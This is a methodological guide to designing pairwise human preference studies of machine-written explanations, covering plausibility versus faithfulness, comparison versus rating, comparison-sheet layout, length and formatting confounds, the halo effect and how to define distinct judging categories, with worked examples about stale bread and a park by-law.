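# Designing pairwise human preference studies of explanations

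## What a comparison of two explanations measures

In a pairwise preference study, people read two explanations of the same thing side by side and say which is better. Researchers run these studies mostly to compare systems that write explanations, which may be two language models, two versions of one model, or a model and a human author. Each system explains every item, such as a legal term or a question with its answer, and the two explanations of an item form a pair. An annotator, who may be an expert or a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online), reads the pair on a form called the comparison sheet and answers a question for each category, or quality being compared, such as clarity. The result is usually the share of items on which annotators preferred one system. For example, they may have found system A clearer on 62 of 100 items.

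In AI research, "explanation" can mean highlights over the words that mattered most to a system's output, a set of facts picked out of a source text, or free text (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*). Here it always means a few sentences of free text that tell a person why an answer holds or what a term means. Such text may include information that the input did not contain (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*), which makes it pleasant to read but hard to check.

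In an invented item, the question is whether a loaf of bread stays fresh longer in the refrigerator or on the counter. The answer is "on the counter", and two systems explain why.

> **Explanation A.** Bread hardens mainly because its starch, which softened during baking, slowly returns to a crystalline form (retrogradation). This happens fastest a little above freezing, so refrigeration speeds it up.
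>
> **Explanation B.** The air inside a refrigerator is very dry. It draws moisture out of the loaf, which makes it hard. The air on the counter is more humid, so the loaf stays soft there.

Explanation A is right, and Explanation B is wrong about the main cause, since bread goes stale in a sealed bag too. An annotator who is a professional baker might choose A on factuality and B on clarity, because A relies on a technical word and B reads like common sense. An annotator who has never thought about starch might choose B on both, having seen plenty of food dry out. Both would be honestly reporting what seemed convincing to them.

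### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, define it as sounding right or seeming believable "regardless of truth", and many readers find Explanation B plausible in this sense. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers, who often conflated the two, to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether an explanation helps people do something, such as make a better decision.

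Suppose the system behind Explanation A had processed thousands of web pages that say "never refrigerate bread" and based its answer only on that advice. Its account of starch would be true of bread but unfaithful, because it would not describe how the system reached its answer, and no annotator could tell. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Schuff and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a thought experiment in which the explanation stays word for word the same but the system behind it is replaced with one that works differently. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful. An annotator who sees only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so that answer cannot show whether the explanation is faithful.

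Researchers who want to test faithfulness therefore experiment on the system. In one common test, which Sun describes, they insert a word into the input; if the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Critics argue that such tests show only whether a system's outputs are consistent with one another, and the dispute is unresolved. Many preference studies can ignore this dispute because the system makes no decision of its own for the explanation to reflect. This is the case when the designer gives each system the correct answer and asks only for an explanation, or asks what a term means.

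Measuring how useful an explanation is requires giving readers a task. With the bread item, an experimenter could ask whether an airtight bag would make the refrigerator a good place for the loaf. Readers who trusted B would say yes, though the bread would still go stale, while readers of A would have reason to doubt it. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) reports similar tests, in which lay people tried to answer questions with the help of machine-written explanations. The explanations were far from satisfactory as help, and their similarity to a reference explanation did not predict well how much they would help.

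A useful explanation need not be faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system worked. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for a court that wants to know why a system predicted reoffending, though not for the owner of the loaf, who needs an explanation that is true of bread. A designer has to know which of these readers the study is for.

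A preference measures plausibility directly and the other two only by inference. Inferring usefulness from preference assumes that people like what helps them, and that assumption needs its own evidence. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats perceived quality and effect on decisions as separate targets, and in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer was correct. Even a category named "factuality" records only which explanation the annotator believes is more factual, and that belief becomes more accurate the more the annotator knows or can look up.

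Plausibility also depends as much on the reader as on the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Schuff and colleagues argue that researchers can still assess quality objectively within a suitable group of similar readers, but that the finding holds for that group. A report that annotators preferred system A is therefore incomplete unless it describes who the annotators were.

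### Comparing against rating

The main alternative to comparison is absolute rating: the annotator reads one explanation at a time and gives it a score, often from 1 to 5. People use such scales differently. A simple model writes annotator *a*'s rating of explanation *i* as

rating = qᵢ + bₐ + noise,

where qᵢ is the quality of the explanation and bₐ is the annotator's leniency. When the same annotator weighs explanation *i* against explanation *j*, what counts is qᵢ − qⱼ plus noise, and bₐ drops out.

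With numbers, let a harsh annotator be inclined to give Explanation A a 3 and Explanation B a 2, and a lenient one a 5 and a 4. Both think A better. If the harsh annotator happens to rate A and the lenient one rates B, the scores are 3 and 4, and B comes out ahead. Had each of them compared the two, A would have won twice. (Having both annotators rate both explanations would also have cured this, at the price of more ratings.)

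Subtracting one score from the other removes the annotator's leniency, but it also removes the level of quality. Scores of 5 and 4 yield the same preference as scores of 2 and 1. If annotators prefer system A on 70 items out of 100, both systems may be excellent, or both may be writing nonsense. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers often preferred GPT-3's explanations to human-written ones. But when the study then collected absolute ratings, all three annotators accepted only 46.3% of the model's explanations on one task and 31.5% on another.

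In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) carefully tested whether comparison also makes annotators agree more. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five categories, including composition and brush technique. They first scored every painting in their genre from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared the same paintings in pairs, with the option to state no preference. All of them had reference paintings to fix the scale, but their mean scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The paintings may account for part of the spread in means, since each group of five saw a different genre.

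Zhao and colleagues then built a consensus ranking from each panel and checked how often a specialist's own ranking put two paintings in the same order as the consensus. The average rate was 0.787 for rankings from pairs and 0.694 for rankings from scores. Differences in leniency cannot explain that gap, because ranking each specialist's scores separately removes them. Ties might explain it, since a five-point scale gives many of the fifty paintings in a genre the same score. The number of judgments might also explain it, since each painting received one score per specialist and category but an average of about 24 comparisons, and more judgments make a ranking more stable.

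A fairer test compares single judgments with single judgments. For each pair of paintings that a specialist had compared directly, the researchers worked out which one the specialist's scores implied was better. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the direct comparisons and on 28.7% in the preferences implied by their scores. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.309 for the implied preferences. So the advantage of direct comparison does not come only from the larger number of comparisons. It may come partly from familiarity, because the specialists always scored the paintings first.

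The comparisons took about 108 of the project's 115 hours, mostly because fifty paintings were ranked against each other. A study of two systems needs only one pair per item, and the annotator reads each explanation once whichever method the designer picks. Comparisons take longer with more systems, because *k* systems make k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is one pair for two systems and ten for five.

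A larger reservation is that people compared paintings, not explanations. A viewer can see two paintings at a glance, but an annotator must remember one explanation while reading the other. Explanations can also be checked against facts, which can't settle which painting has the better composition. In work on text, comparison has a smaller and less consistent advantage. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors with two translations in view, and simply choosing the better of two. Simply choosing did very slightly better than marking errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors with both translations in view did clearly better, with alpha reaching 0.25 for Chinese to English and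 0.36 for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that simply choosing forces annotators to weigh accuracy, style and much else at once, while marking errors makes the reasons for their decision explicit.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports that for coherence, ranking several summaries was much more reliable than scoring them, but for repetition it was less reliable. Most summaries had no repetition and got the top score, so there were few differences to rank. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for these studies; only figures in the same row can be compared.

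| Study | Material | Judged one at a time | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Song and colleagues | Translations, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | Translations, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* | Summaries, coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* | Summaries, repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |

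An older experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from seeing the alternatives together, whatever form the answer takes. In *RankME* (2018), crowdworkers assessed short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Some used a six-point scale. Others gave open-ended numbers relative to a reference text, so that a text twice as good got twice the reference's number. A third method also used open-ended numbers but showed all three systems' texts at once, and it produced the best agreement. For naturalness, the intra-class correlation (another measure of agreement) was 0.12 with the six-point scale, 0.27 with open-ended numbers and 0.42 with the texts shown together. The figures were 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68 for overall quality, and 0.78, 0.79 and 0.82 for informativeness.

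Those figures come from annotators who judged one category per task. When annotators judged all three together, agreement on naturalness and quality fell close to zero under most methods. Agreement on informativeness was highest with the six-point scale, at 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the method that showed competing outputs together. *RankME* shows that an annotator can look at several outputs together and still give each one a number. It is not evidence that numerical ratings work better than choices, because it classes its method as relative ranking and did not test a plain choice between two texts.

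A preference between two explanations doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so a comparison sheet can also ask that about each one. The risk is that a mediocre explanation looks acceptable beside a dreadful one. Song and colleagues' study of translation gives some reassurance, since seeing two translations side by side helped annotators notice subtle errors without changing the absolute evaluation of the systems. But those annotators were professionals using a detailed error scheme, and crowdworkers answering a yes-or-no question may be easier to sway.

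The designer of a study first has to decide what goes on the comparison sheet, which categories to ask about, and whether annotators may answer that neither explanation is better. The designer then decides how to order the explanations and hide their sources, what the guidelines say, and how many annotators judge each item. The last decisions are how many comparisons to collect, how to analyse them, and how to check that the preferred explanations are actually better.

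## Laying out the comparison sheet

The comparison sheet contains nearly everything an annotator knows about a pair, so its layout can change the result. Two early studies of machine-written explanations published very different sheets. In one, legal scholars answered five questions about each pair and looked up the court cases that the explanations cited. In the other, crowdworkers answered a single question in about thirty seconds. Newer models have since replaced the ones these studies compared, but both studies are still useful as examples of method.

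### Legal terms compared by two scholars

Laws often use vague terms. One American statute, for instance, lets the government require ships to carry "navigation equipment". Lawyers learn what such a term covers by reading how courts have applied it. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, tested whether GPT-4 explained such terms better when given sentences from court decisions.

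The study compared two systems on 42 terms from the United States Code, the collected federal statutes. In the baseline, GPT-4 received the term, the provision it came from, and an instruction to explain how courts had used the term. The augmented system also received sentences from court decisions that people had already marked as highly useful for interpreting the term. The study therefore shows how GPT-4 performed with hand-picked material, not with the output of a working search tool.

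For each of 42 terms, two systems each wrote a short explanation of about one sentence and a long one of about ten, for a total of 168 texts. The researchers paired short with short and long with long, giving 84 pairs. For one term, "leadership role in an organization", the collection had no highly useful sentences, so both systems worked from almost the same information. Differences within that term's two pairs could reflect little more than random variation between two runs of GPT-4. Designers can catch such items by checking before annotation that the systems received different inputs.

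The sheet had the term and the source provision at the top and the two explanations side by side below. Under the explanations were five rows, one each for factuality, clarity, relevance, information richness and on-pointedness. In each row the annotator marked the better explanation, or neither, and could add a comment in a notes column. The two annotators were legal scholars with long experience of annotating legal texts, and each term went to only one of them. They did not know the technical details of the systems, but both were co-authors of the paper and probably knew which result would make it better.

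Raters preferred the augmented system in all five categories, and more strongly for long explanations than for short ones. They never preferred the baseline on factuality. The baseline's best category was clarity.

The paper presents these results as bar charts and gives no counts in its text, so "never preferred the baseline" could describe very different outcomes. Of the 42 short pairs, the augmented system might have won 40 on factuality, with no preference on the other 2, or won 15, with no preference on 27. A small table of wins, losses and no-preference answers would have shown the actual split. The paper also reports no agreement coefficient, and the researchers could not have calculated one because no two people judged the same pair.

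### One question for crowdworkers

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with crowdworkers' explanations from three existing datasets. The explanations in CoS-E and ECQA are for answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Those in e-SNLI are for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers drew 250 items for each dataset and had three annotators judge every pair, for 750 judgments per comparison. The sheet showed the question, the correct answer and the two explanations, and asked which explanation better explained the answer. Annotators who could not choose ticked "both equally good" or "both equally bad", and the researchers counted these answers as ties. The sheet templates are in a public repository, *few shot explanations* (2022), so a designer can start from them.

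GPT-3 followed example explanations in its prompt, which at first came from the datasets. The researchers then wrote better examples and ran the comparison again. They also compared GPT-3's two sets of explanations with each other. The table gives the share of judgments for each answer, with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dataset | Explanation X | Explanation Y | X better | Tie | Y better | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
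| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, dataset examples | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | GPT-3, dataset examples | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 6.9% | 13.5% | 79.6% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, dataset examples | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
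| ECQA | GPT-3, dataset examples | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 15.9% | 9.5% | 74.7% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, dataset examples | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3, dataset examples | GPT-3, researchers' examples | 30.8% | 26.8% | 42.4% | 0.5 |

An alpha between 0.2 and 0.5 is low to moderate, so the three annotators often disagreed about the same pair. The totals also depend heavily on which explanations GPT-3's were compared with. CoS-E contains many ungrammatical explanations. For the question of what results from applying for a job, it explains the answer "being employed" with "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome", and all three annotators preferred that, although it does little more than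 repeat the answer.

Such a win can mean little, because the losing explanations may be very poor. GPT-3's explanations of the everyday questions beat those in CoS-E, which averaged −0.9 on a scale from −1, where nobody accepts an explanation, to 1, where everybody does. GPT-3's averaged 0.5. Even with the researchers' better examples in the prompt, fewer than half of GPT-3's explanations satisfied all three annotators in the absolute ratings. If two acceptances out of three are enough, the share rises to 77.9% for the everyday questions and 51.0% for the sentence pairs, so a report has to state its threshold.

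A sheet can collect both a separate judgment of each explanation and a comparison between them. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators check each response separately for basic requirements, such as factual grounding and safety, before comparing the responses. With two explanations, this adds as few as two yes-or-no questions to the sheet, one for each explanation.

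### How much context to show

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each question and told annotators to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. In pilot tests, the researchers found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Earlier studies avoided this problem by using only questions that the model answered correctly, but this can make a model's explanations look better than they usually are.

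The sheet also hid the other answer options, because some questions had more than one reasonable answer. This put ECQA at a disadvantage, since its explanations cover why the other options are wrong as well as why the correct one is right. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The answer is "meow", and the ECQA explanation starts with the statement that a cat can meow "but cannot see the king", which makes sense only to someone who knows that "see king" was an option. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the options may have biased annotators slightly against ECQA. GPT-3 finished 1.2 percentage points ahead of ECQA in the second round, so even a slight bias could have decided which came first.

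The sheet should show annotators whatever the explanations assume they know, but not material that only one system received. Savelka and colleagues printed only the source provision, which both systems had. If they had also printed the court sentences, which only the augmented system had, its explanations would have matched the text in front of the annotator, and the baseline's would have seemed unsupported.

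Reference material is safer to show annotators when both systems have used it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators skim the source document behind both responses before comparing them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* supplies reference notes so that annotators don't have to rely on intuition, but its sheet also includes the model's own analysis of what the user wants. If that analysis is wrong, annotators who read it first may adopt it and then judge a response that makes the same mistake to be correct.

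The sheet should also state who the explanation is for. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that people's preference between the same two models could flip when the stated use of the summaries changed. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) reports a similar effect for questions that omit details a good answer would depend on. When annotators learned more about what the person asking wanted, the models' win rates could change substantially. Agreement was much higher on pairs where one response met more of the stated needs than the other. Without that information, annotators will imagine different readers. For example, someone teaching apprentice bakers may well want an explanation of stale bread to include the word "retrogradation", but an ordinary shopper probably doesn't.

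### Matching length and formatting

Savelka and colleagues had a good reason to pair explanations by length: a ten-sentence explanation has room for more detail than a one-sentence one, so it would probably win on information richness whichever system wrote it. But they controlled length only by asking GPT-4 for "about" one or ten sentences, and a sentence with three case citations can be several times as long as one with none. The paper does not report word counts.

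In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had experts write and select model answers that follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Three senior scholars then compared two language models on 150 new questions. They preferred the model trained on the experts' answers in 51.3% of judgments and the model trained without them in 14.4%. But the preferred model's answers averaged 340 words and the other's 152. The difference in length correlated with winning at 0.355, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

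Sencar and colleagues say they wanted fuller answers that set out context and scholarly disagreement, so they intended some of the extra length as an improvement. That is reasonable, but they accept that their study can't separate the effect of that improvement from a simple preference for longer text.

A simple check is to split the results by which explanation was longer. Suppose system A wins 64 of 100 pairs. It wins 56 of the 80 pairs where its explanation is longer (70%), but only 8 of the 20 where it is shorter (40%). If A's explanation had been longer in just half of the pairs and these rates had held, A would have won about 55% and lost most of its lead.

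The designer can avoid much of this by giving both systems the same word range and asking for a new explanation when one falls outside it. Shortening a long explanation is worse, because the cut may remove a step the explanation depends on. The two explanations of stale bread, at 29 and 33 words, are close enough in length. Matching lengths is wrong, however, when the study is meant to predict how people will react to the systems in everyday use. The designer should then let each system write at its usual length and give the lengths in the report.

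Long explanations also strain the annotator's memory. *DxHF* (2025) describes a layout that breaks both texts into single claims and keeps the original text in view while annotators compare the claims. Keeping the original visible is especially important for explanations, because a list of true claims may not explain anything if the steps between them are missing.

Formatting, like length, can influence a judgment. Sencar and colleagues had annotators read answers in a spreadsheet that showed asterisks and other formatting codes, and told them to ignore the codes. Wiegreffe and colleagues told crowdworkers to overlook small spelling and grammar errors. Unless the study is also comparing tidiness of presentation, it is safer to clean up both texts in the same way beforehand, because people may not be able to ignore a distraction even when told to.

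### One question or several

A single question is quick to answer and leaves the annotator to decide how much weight to give accuracy, clarity and other qualities. Several questions take longer but can show that two systems are good at different things. The legal sheet had five questions per pair, so 84 pairs produced 420 answers.

A single overall question can miss differences between explanations. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), which applies a similar approach to Chinese law, two legal experts scored explanations of 16 terms from 1 to 10 in five categories. Machine-written explanations that drew on court cases averaged 7.21 and explanations by legal professionals averaged 7.02, so an overall question might have shown little difference. But the professionals' explanations scored higher on accuracy (7.68 against 7.18) and lower on comprehensiveness (6.12 against 7.15)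 and readability (6.26 against 7.18). A judge checking a point of law could reasonably prefer the professionals' explanation, while a student new to the term could prefer the machine-written one.

Separate questions also let the designer see when annotators choose one answer for one quality and the other answer for another. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators choose which of two answers seems more human and which they prefer. The study then counts how often the two majority choices differ, as when most people prefer the answer that seems less human.

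If the sheet has both category questions and an overall one, the overall question should probably come last, because an annotator who has already picked a winner may want the other answers to match that choice. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* has annotators highlight the passages they liked and disliked before they choose, which at least makes them look closely at both texts.

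### Room for comments

Savelka and colleagues encouraged comments but did not require them. On clarity, the notes column gave the researchers information that a count of preferences could not. The scholars often complained about badly formatted citations in both systems' explanations, and the researchers traced the augmented system's formatting errors to the citations in its prompt, which would be easy to fix. But the scholars gave no reasons for preferring the augmented system on relevance, and they described no specific problems with information richness or on-pointedness. People readily write down a specific fault but are less likely to explain a general impression unless asked.

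One remedy is to make people give reasons. *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), in which professionals compare slide presentations, requires one to three sentences for every category, together with up to three tags from a prepared list, such as "B lacks logical flow". Tags are easy to count, though a list nudges people towards the reasons already on it. Sentences take time to write. At thirty seconds a comment, they would have added three and a half hours to the legal study's 420 answers.

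*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) compared interactive pages made by a language model with ordinary chat replies, and asked for detailed reasons on only some pairs. Annotators gave a reason for each category in 40% of the comparisons and a single overall comment in the rest. A language model then sorted the comments by theme. Annotators preferred the interactive pages 87.4% of the time when their comments concerned the organisation of information, and least often, 59.0% of the time, when they concerned relevance and efficiency.

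The sheet needs a separate box for problems with the task itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a comment field to ask whether anything was unclear or had gone wrong, and Sencar and colleagues reserved their notes field mainly for cases such as truncated or garbled text. Reports of such problems are easy to overlook when they are mixed in with reasons for a preference, and a truncated explanation may then be counted as having lost on its merits.

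### Looking up sources

Savelka and colleagues asked their annotators to confirm that every cited case existed. The researchers were surprised to find that a large majority of the baseline's citations were real. But several of the cases could not be verified, and even correct citations often came with invented information about what the case said. Neither problem was found in the augmented system's explanations. This checking probably explains much of the result on factuality, since the researchers themselves thought the baseline's explanations looked excellent on the surface.

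Confirming that a case exists is not enough, though. One of the augmented system's explanations relied on a dissenting opinion, the view of a judge who was outvoted, and another relied on a very old case that a later decision had overturned. Both sources were real, and only an annotator who read them and knew enough law would have realised that they could mislead.

That kind of work is slow. If each long explanation cites four cases and each case takes three minutes to check, a pair takes 24 minutes and the 42 long pairs take almost 17 hours. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid crowdworkers 12 cents per judgment, and each judgment took about 30 seconds, so 750 judgments took a little over six hours and cost $90. Nobody can check much in 30 seconds, so the workers' choices reflect how convincing the explanations were to people who mostly relied on what they already knew. That may be enough for everyday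 questions but would not be for case law.

If the budget doesn't cover having annotators look things up, the designer can have one qualified person check the claims in every explanation and report the errors separately. The designer should then leave factuality off the comparison sheet, because annotators would be guessing at something the checker already knows. If annotators may look things up, the designer should state this on the sheet and give all of them the same links. Otherwise some will search and others won't, which will cause part of their disagreement.

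For the loaf of bread, a sheet with two categories might look like this:

| Part of the sheet | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| Item | Does a loaf of bread stay fresh longer in the refrigerator or on the counter? |
| Answer | On the counter. Please treat this as correct. |
| Reader | An adult with no training in chemistry who wants to know where to keep bread |
| Explanations | Two texts of similar length, side by side, in the same plain formatting |
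| Sources | Links to two reference works on baking, with about five minutes allowed for checking |
| Each explanation separately | Is Explanation 1 acceptable? Is Explanation 2 acceptable? |
| Comparison | Which explanation is more accurate? Which is clearer? (Explanation 1, Explanation 2 or no preference) |
| Reasons | One sentence for each category, required on a random third of the sheets |
| Problems | Was anything missing, cut off or unclear? |

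## Choosing and defining the categories

The simplest comparison sheet has one question, "Which explanation is better?", and leaves annotators to decide what "better" means. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what goes into such an overall judgment. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models and by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Both groups saw two texts at a time but judged each one separately, so the experiment tested ratings rather than choices between texts.

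The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misreporting something in the request) lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they were very rare.

A single score can hide large differences between models. Annotators found eight of the ten error types more often in Falcon 40B's texts than in MPT 30B's. For example, they marked 8.06% of Falcon's texts as inconsistent with the request, compared with 3.06% of MPT's. Yet Falcon's average overall score was slightly higher, at 3.79 against 3.76.

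People may still mind factual errors when they notice them. Hosking and colleagues told the error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google but didn't tell the other group to, so that group may have missed many mistakes. Either way, a designer who cares about accuracy can't rely on an overall question to measure it.

### The halo effect

Separate questions help only if annotators answer each one independently. Often an annotator's overall impression influences their answers on individual categories, which is known as the halo effect. An annotator who dislikes an explanation may call it less accurate, less clear and less relevant, even when only one of these is true.

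Hosking and colleagues ran a test that shows how this can happen. In some pairs, they replaced one text with a distractor, which was the same model's answer to a different prompt. A recipe for sloe gin, for example, might appear under a request for a news summary. A distractor should do badly on relevance but no worse than usual on factuality, because a true statement about gin is true whatever request it appears under. The instructions stated explicitly that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

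Annotators did mark the distractors down on relevance and inconsistency, and they rightly treated them like other texts on repetition, refusal and formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors. The researchers suspect that annotators formed a poor first impression of the text and were then more likely to see errors in it.

Part of the result may have a simpler cause, which is that a description matched with the wrong request can seem false. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a toaster, "it weighs 900 grams" looks like a false statement about the toaster. But this kind of mix-up can't easily explain the extra self-contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

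In a pairwise study, the halo effect can make one difference between systems look like several. If annotators like system A's explanations for their clarity and let that impression influence their answers to four other questions, A wins all five categories and appears to be better in five ways.

### The five legal categories

The risk is greater when the definitions overlap. Savelka and colleagues gave their two legal scholars a short definition of each category, some sub-points to focus on, and detailed guidelines that the paper does not include.

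| Category | What a good explanation does | Sub-points |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurately represents the facts, the context and how courts have interpreted the term | Accuracy, objectivity, consistency |
| Clarity | Is understandable and well organised, and conveys the courts' interpretations effectively | Language, structure, coherence, conciseness, consistency |
| Relevance | Relates to the term and addresses it with pertinent information from case law | Pertinence, importance, applicability, currency |
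| Information richness | Gives a comprehensive, deep and nuanced understanding of the term | Depth, breadth, perspectives, contextual details, nuance |
| On-pointedness | Stays focused on the term, how courts interpret it and what it implies in law | Focus, precision, integration |

Clarity and information richness complement each other well. Clarity includes conciseness, while information richness includes breadth and contextual detail, so a long explanation that cites many cases can easily win on richness and lose on clarity.

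Consistency appears under both factuality and clarity. Suppose an explanation says that courts read a term broadly and, two sentences later, that they read it narrowly. One annotator might mark it down on factuality, another on clarity and a third on both. The designer can avoid this disagreement by counting contradictions against factuality and the use of different words for the same thing against clarity.

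Factuality and relevance are also hard to separate. In their discussion of factuality, Savelka and colleagues report that the augmented system often cited state courts on a term from a federal statute, and sometimes cited cases that discussed the same term in a different law. An explanation can describe such cases accurately, but they may not apply, and applicability is a sub-point of relevance. The overturned case that the system cited is a similar example, because currency is also a sub-point of relevance.

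The largest overlap is between relevance and on-pointedness. An explanation could hardly address a term with pertinent information without staying focused on it. The baseline did better on clarity than on any other category, so the scholars did not give the same answer throughout. But the augmented system's win on on-pointedness adds little evidence beyond its win on relevance.

### Rewriting two categories

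Two categories are distinct if one explanation could win on the first and lose on the second. Relevance and on-pointedness pass this test if relevance concerns the best thing in the explanation and on-pointedness concerns the padding around it:

- **Relevance.** Find the statement in each explanation that tells you most about what the term means in this law. Which of the two statements is more useful? Ignore the rest of the text.
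- **On-pointedness.** Cross out every sentence that is not about the meaning of the term, in this law or any other. Which explanation loses the smaller share of its sentences?

We can try these out on a hypothetical town by-law that bans any "vehicle" from the public park. Two systems explain the term, and both explanations are entirely true.

> **Explanation C.** The appeal court held that an electric scooter is a "vehicle" under this by-law because it has a motor. The park opened in 1904 and is famous for its roses.
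>
> **Explanation D.** A traffic court held that a bicycle is a "vehicle" under the highway code because it carries a person on wheels. Another traffic court later held the same of a tricycle.

Under the original definitions, an annotator could mark C down in both categories because of the roses, or mark D down in both because it relies on the wrong law. Under the new definitions, C wins for relevance because it reports a ruling on this by-law. D wins for on-pointedness because both of its sentences are about the meaning of "vehicle", while only half of C's text is on point.

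The new version of on-pointedness works only alongside a category that rewards content. An explanation that consisted only of "Courts have often discussed the meaning of this term" would have nothing crossed out but would still be useless.

If nobody on the team can invent a pair of explanations that separates two categories, the designer should merge them. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes categories for evaluating Russian-language models, five authors reviewed all 231 possible pairings of their draft categories. They merged the 13.8% of pairings that at least three of them thought were correlated, which left 13 categories. This is an easy first check, but it depends on the designers' opinions, and annotators may see overlaps that the designers do not.

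### Judging the text before its context

Wiegreffe and colleagues used a form that protects some answers from the halo effect by controlling what annotators know when they answer. After running their comparisons, they wondered whether crowdworkers were just reacting to surface features such as grammar, so they had annotators rate single explanations on seven qualities. The paper refers to seven questions but lists six, because the first produces two of the scores.

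| What the annotator sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | How factual is it? | Generally false, partly or sometimes true, generally true, need more information |
| Explanation only | Is it grammatical? | Yes, no |
| Question and answer added | Does it provide new facts, information or reasoning? | Yes, no |
| Question and answer added | If so, is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? | Yes, no |
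| Question and answer added | If so, how much information does it give to justify the answer? | Not enough, enough, too much |
| Question and answer added | Is it acceptable? | Yes, no |

The first question measures factuality and generality, which here means that a reader can tell whether the statement is true without knowing more. Annotators answer it before they see the question that the explanation is meant to answer, so they can't mark the explanation down on factuality for failing to answer that question, as people did with the distractors. The drawback is that some explanations make no sense on their own.

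In early trials, the researchers noticed that some explanations just reworded the question and answer as a statement. Such a text can be true and grammatical but explain nothing, a fault that a broad category such as "informativeness" would blur. Raters therefore judge first whether the explanation contains any new information, then whether that information matters, and only then whether there is enough of it.

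The researchers asked about acceptability in a separate run. Acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.25 with generality, 0.22 with support for the answer, 0.17 with factuality and only 0.05 with new information. So no single quality strongly predicted whether people accepted an explanation, and one that added nothing could still be accepted. A designer who thinks vacuous explanations are bad needs to ask raters directly whether an explanation adds anything new.

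The form needs some changes before annotators can use it for comparisons. They could first read both explanations without the question and say which is more accurate, then see the question and say which is more relevant. Conditional questions are harder to adapt because both explanations have to qualify. If 80% of each system's explanations add something new, and the two systems' failures are unrelated, both explanations will qualify in 64% of pairs. The other 36% need a rule, such as counting an explanation with new information as the winner over one without it.

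### A rubric with examples

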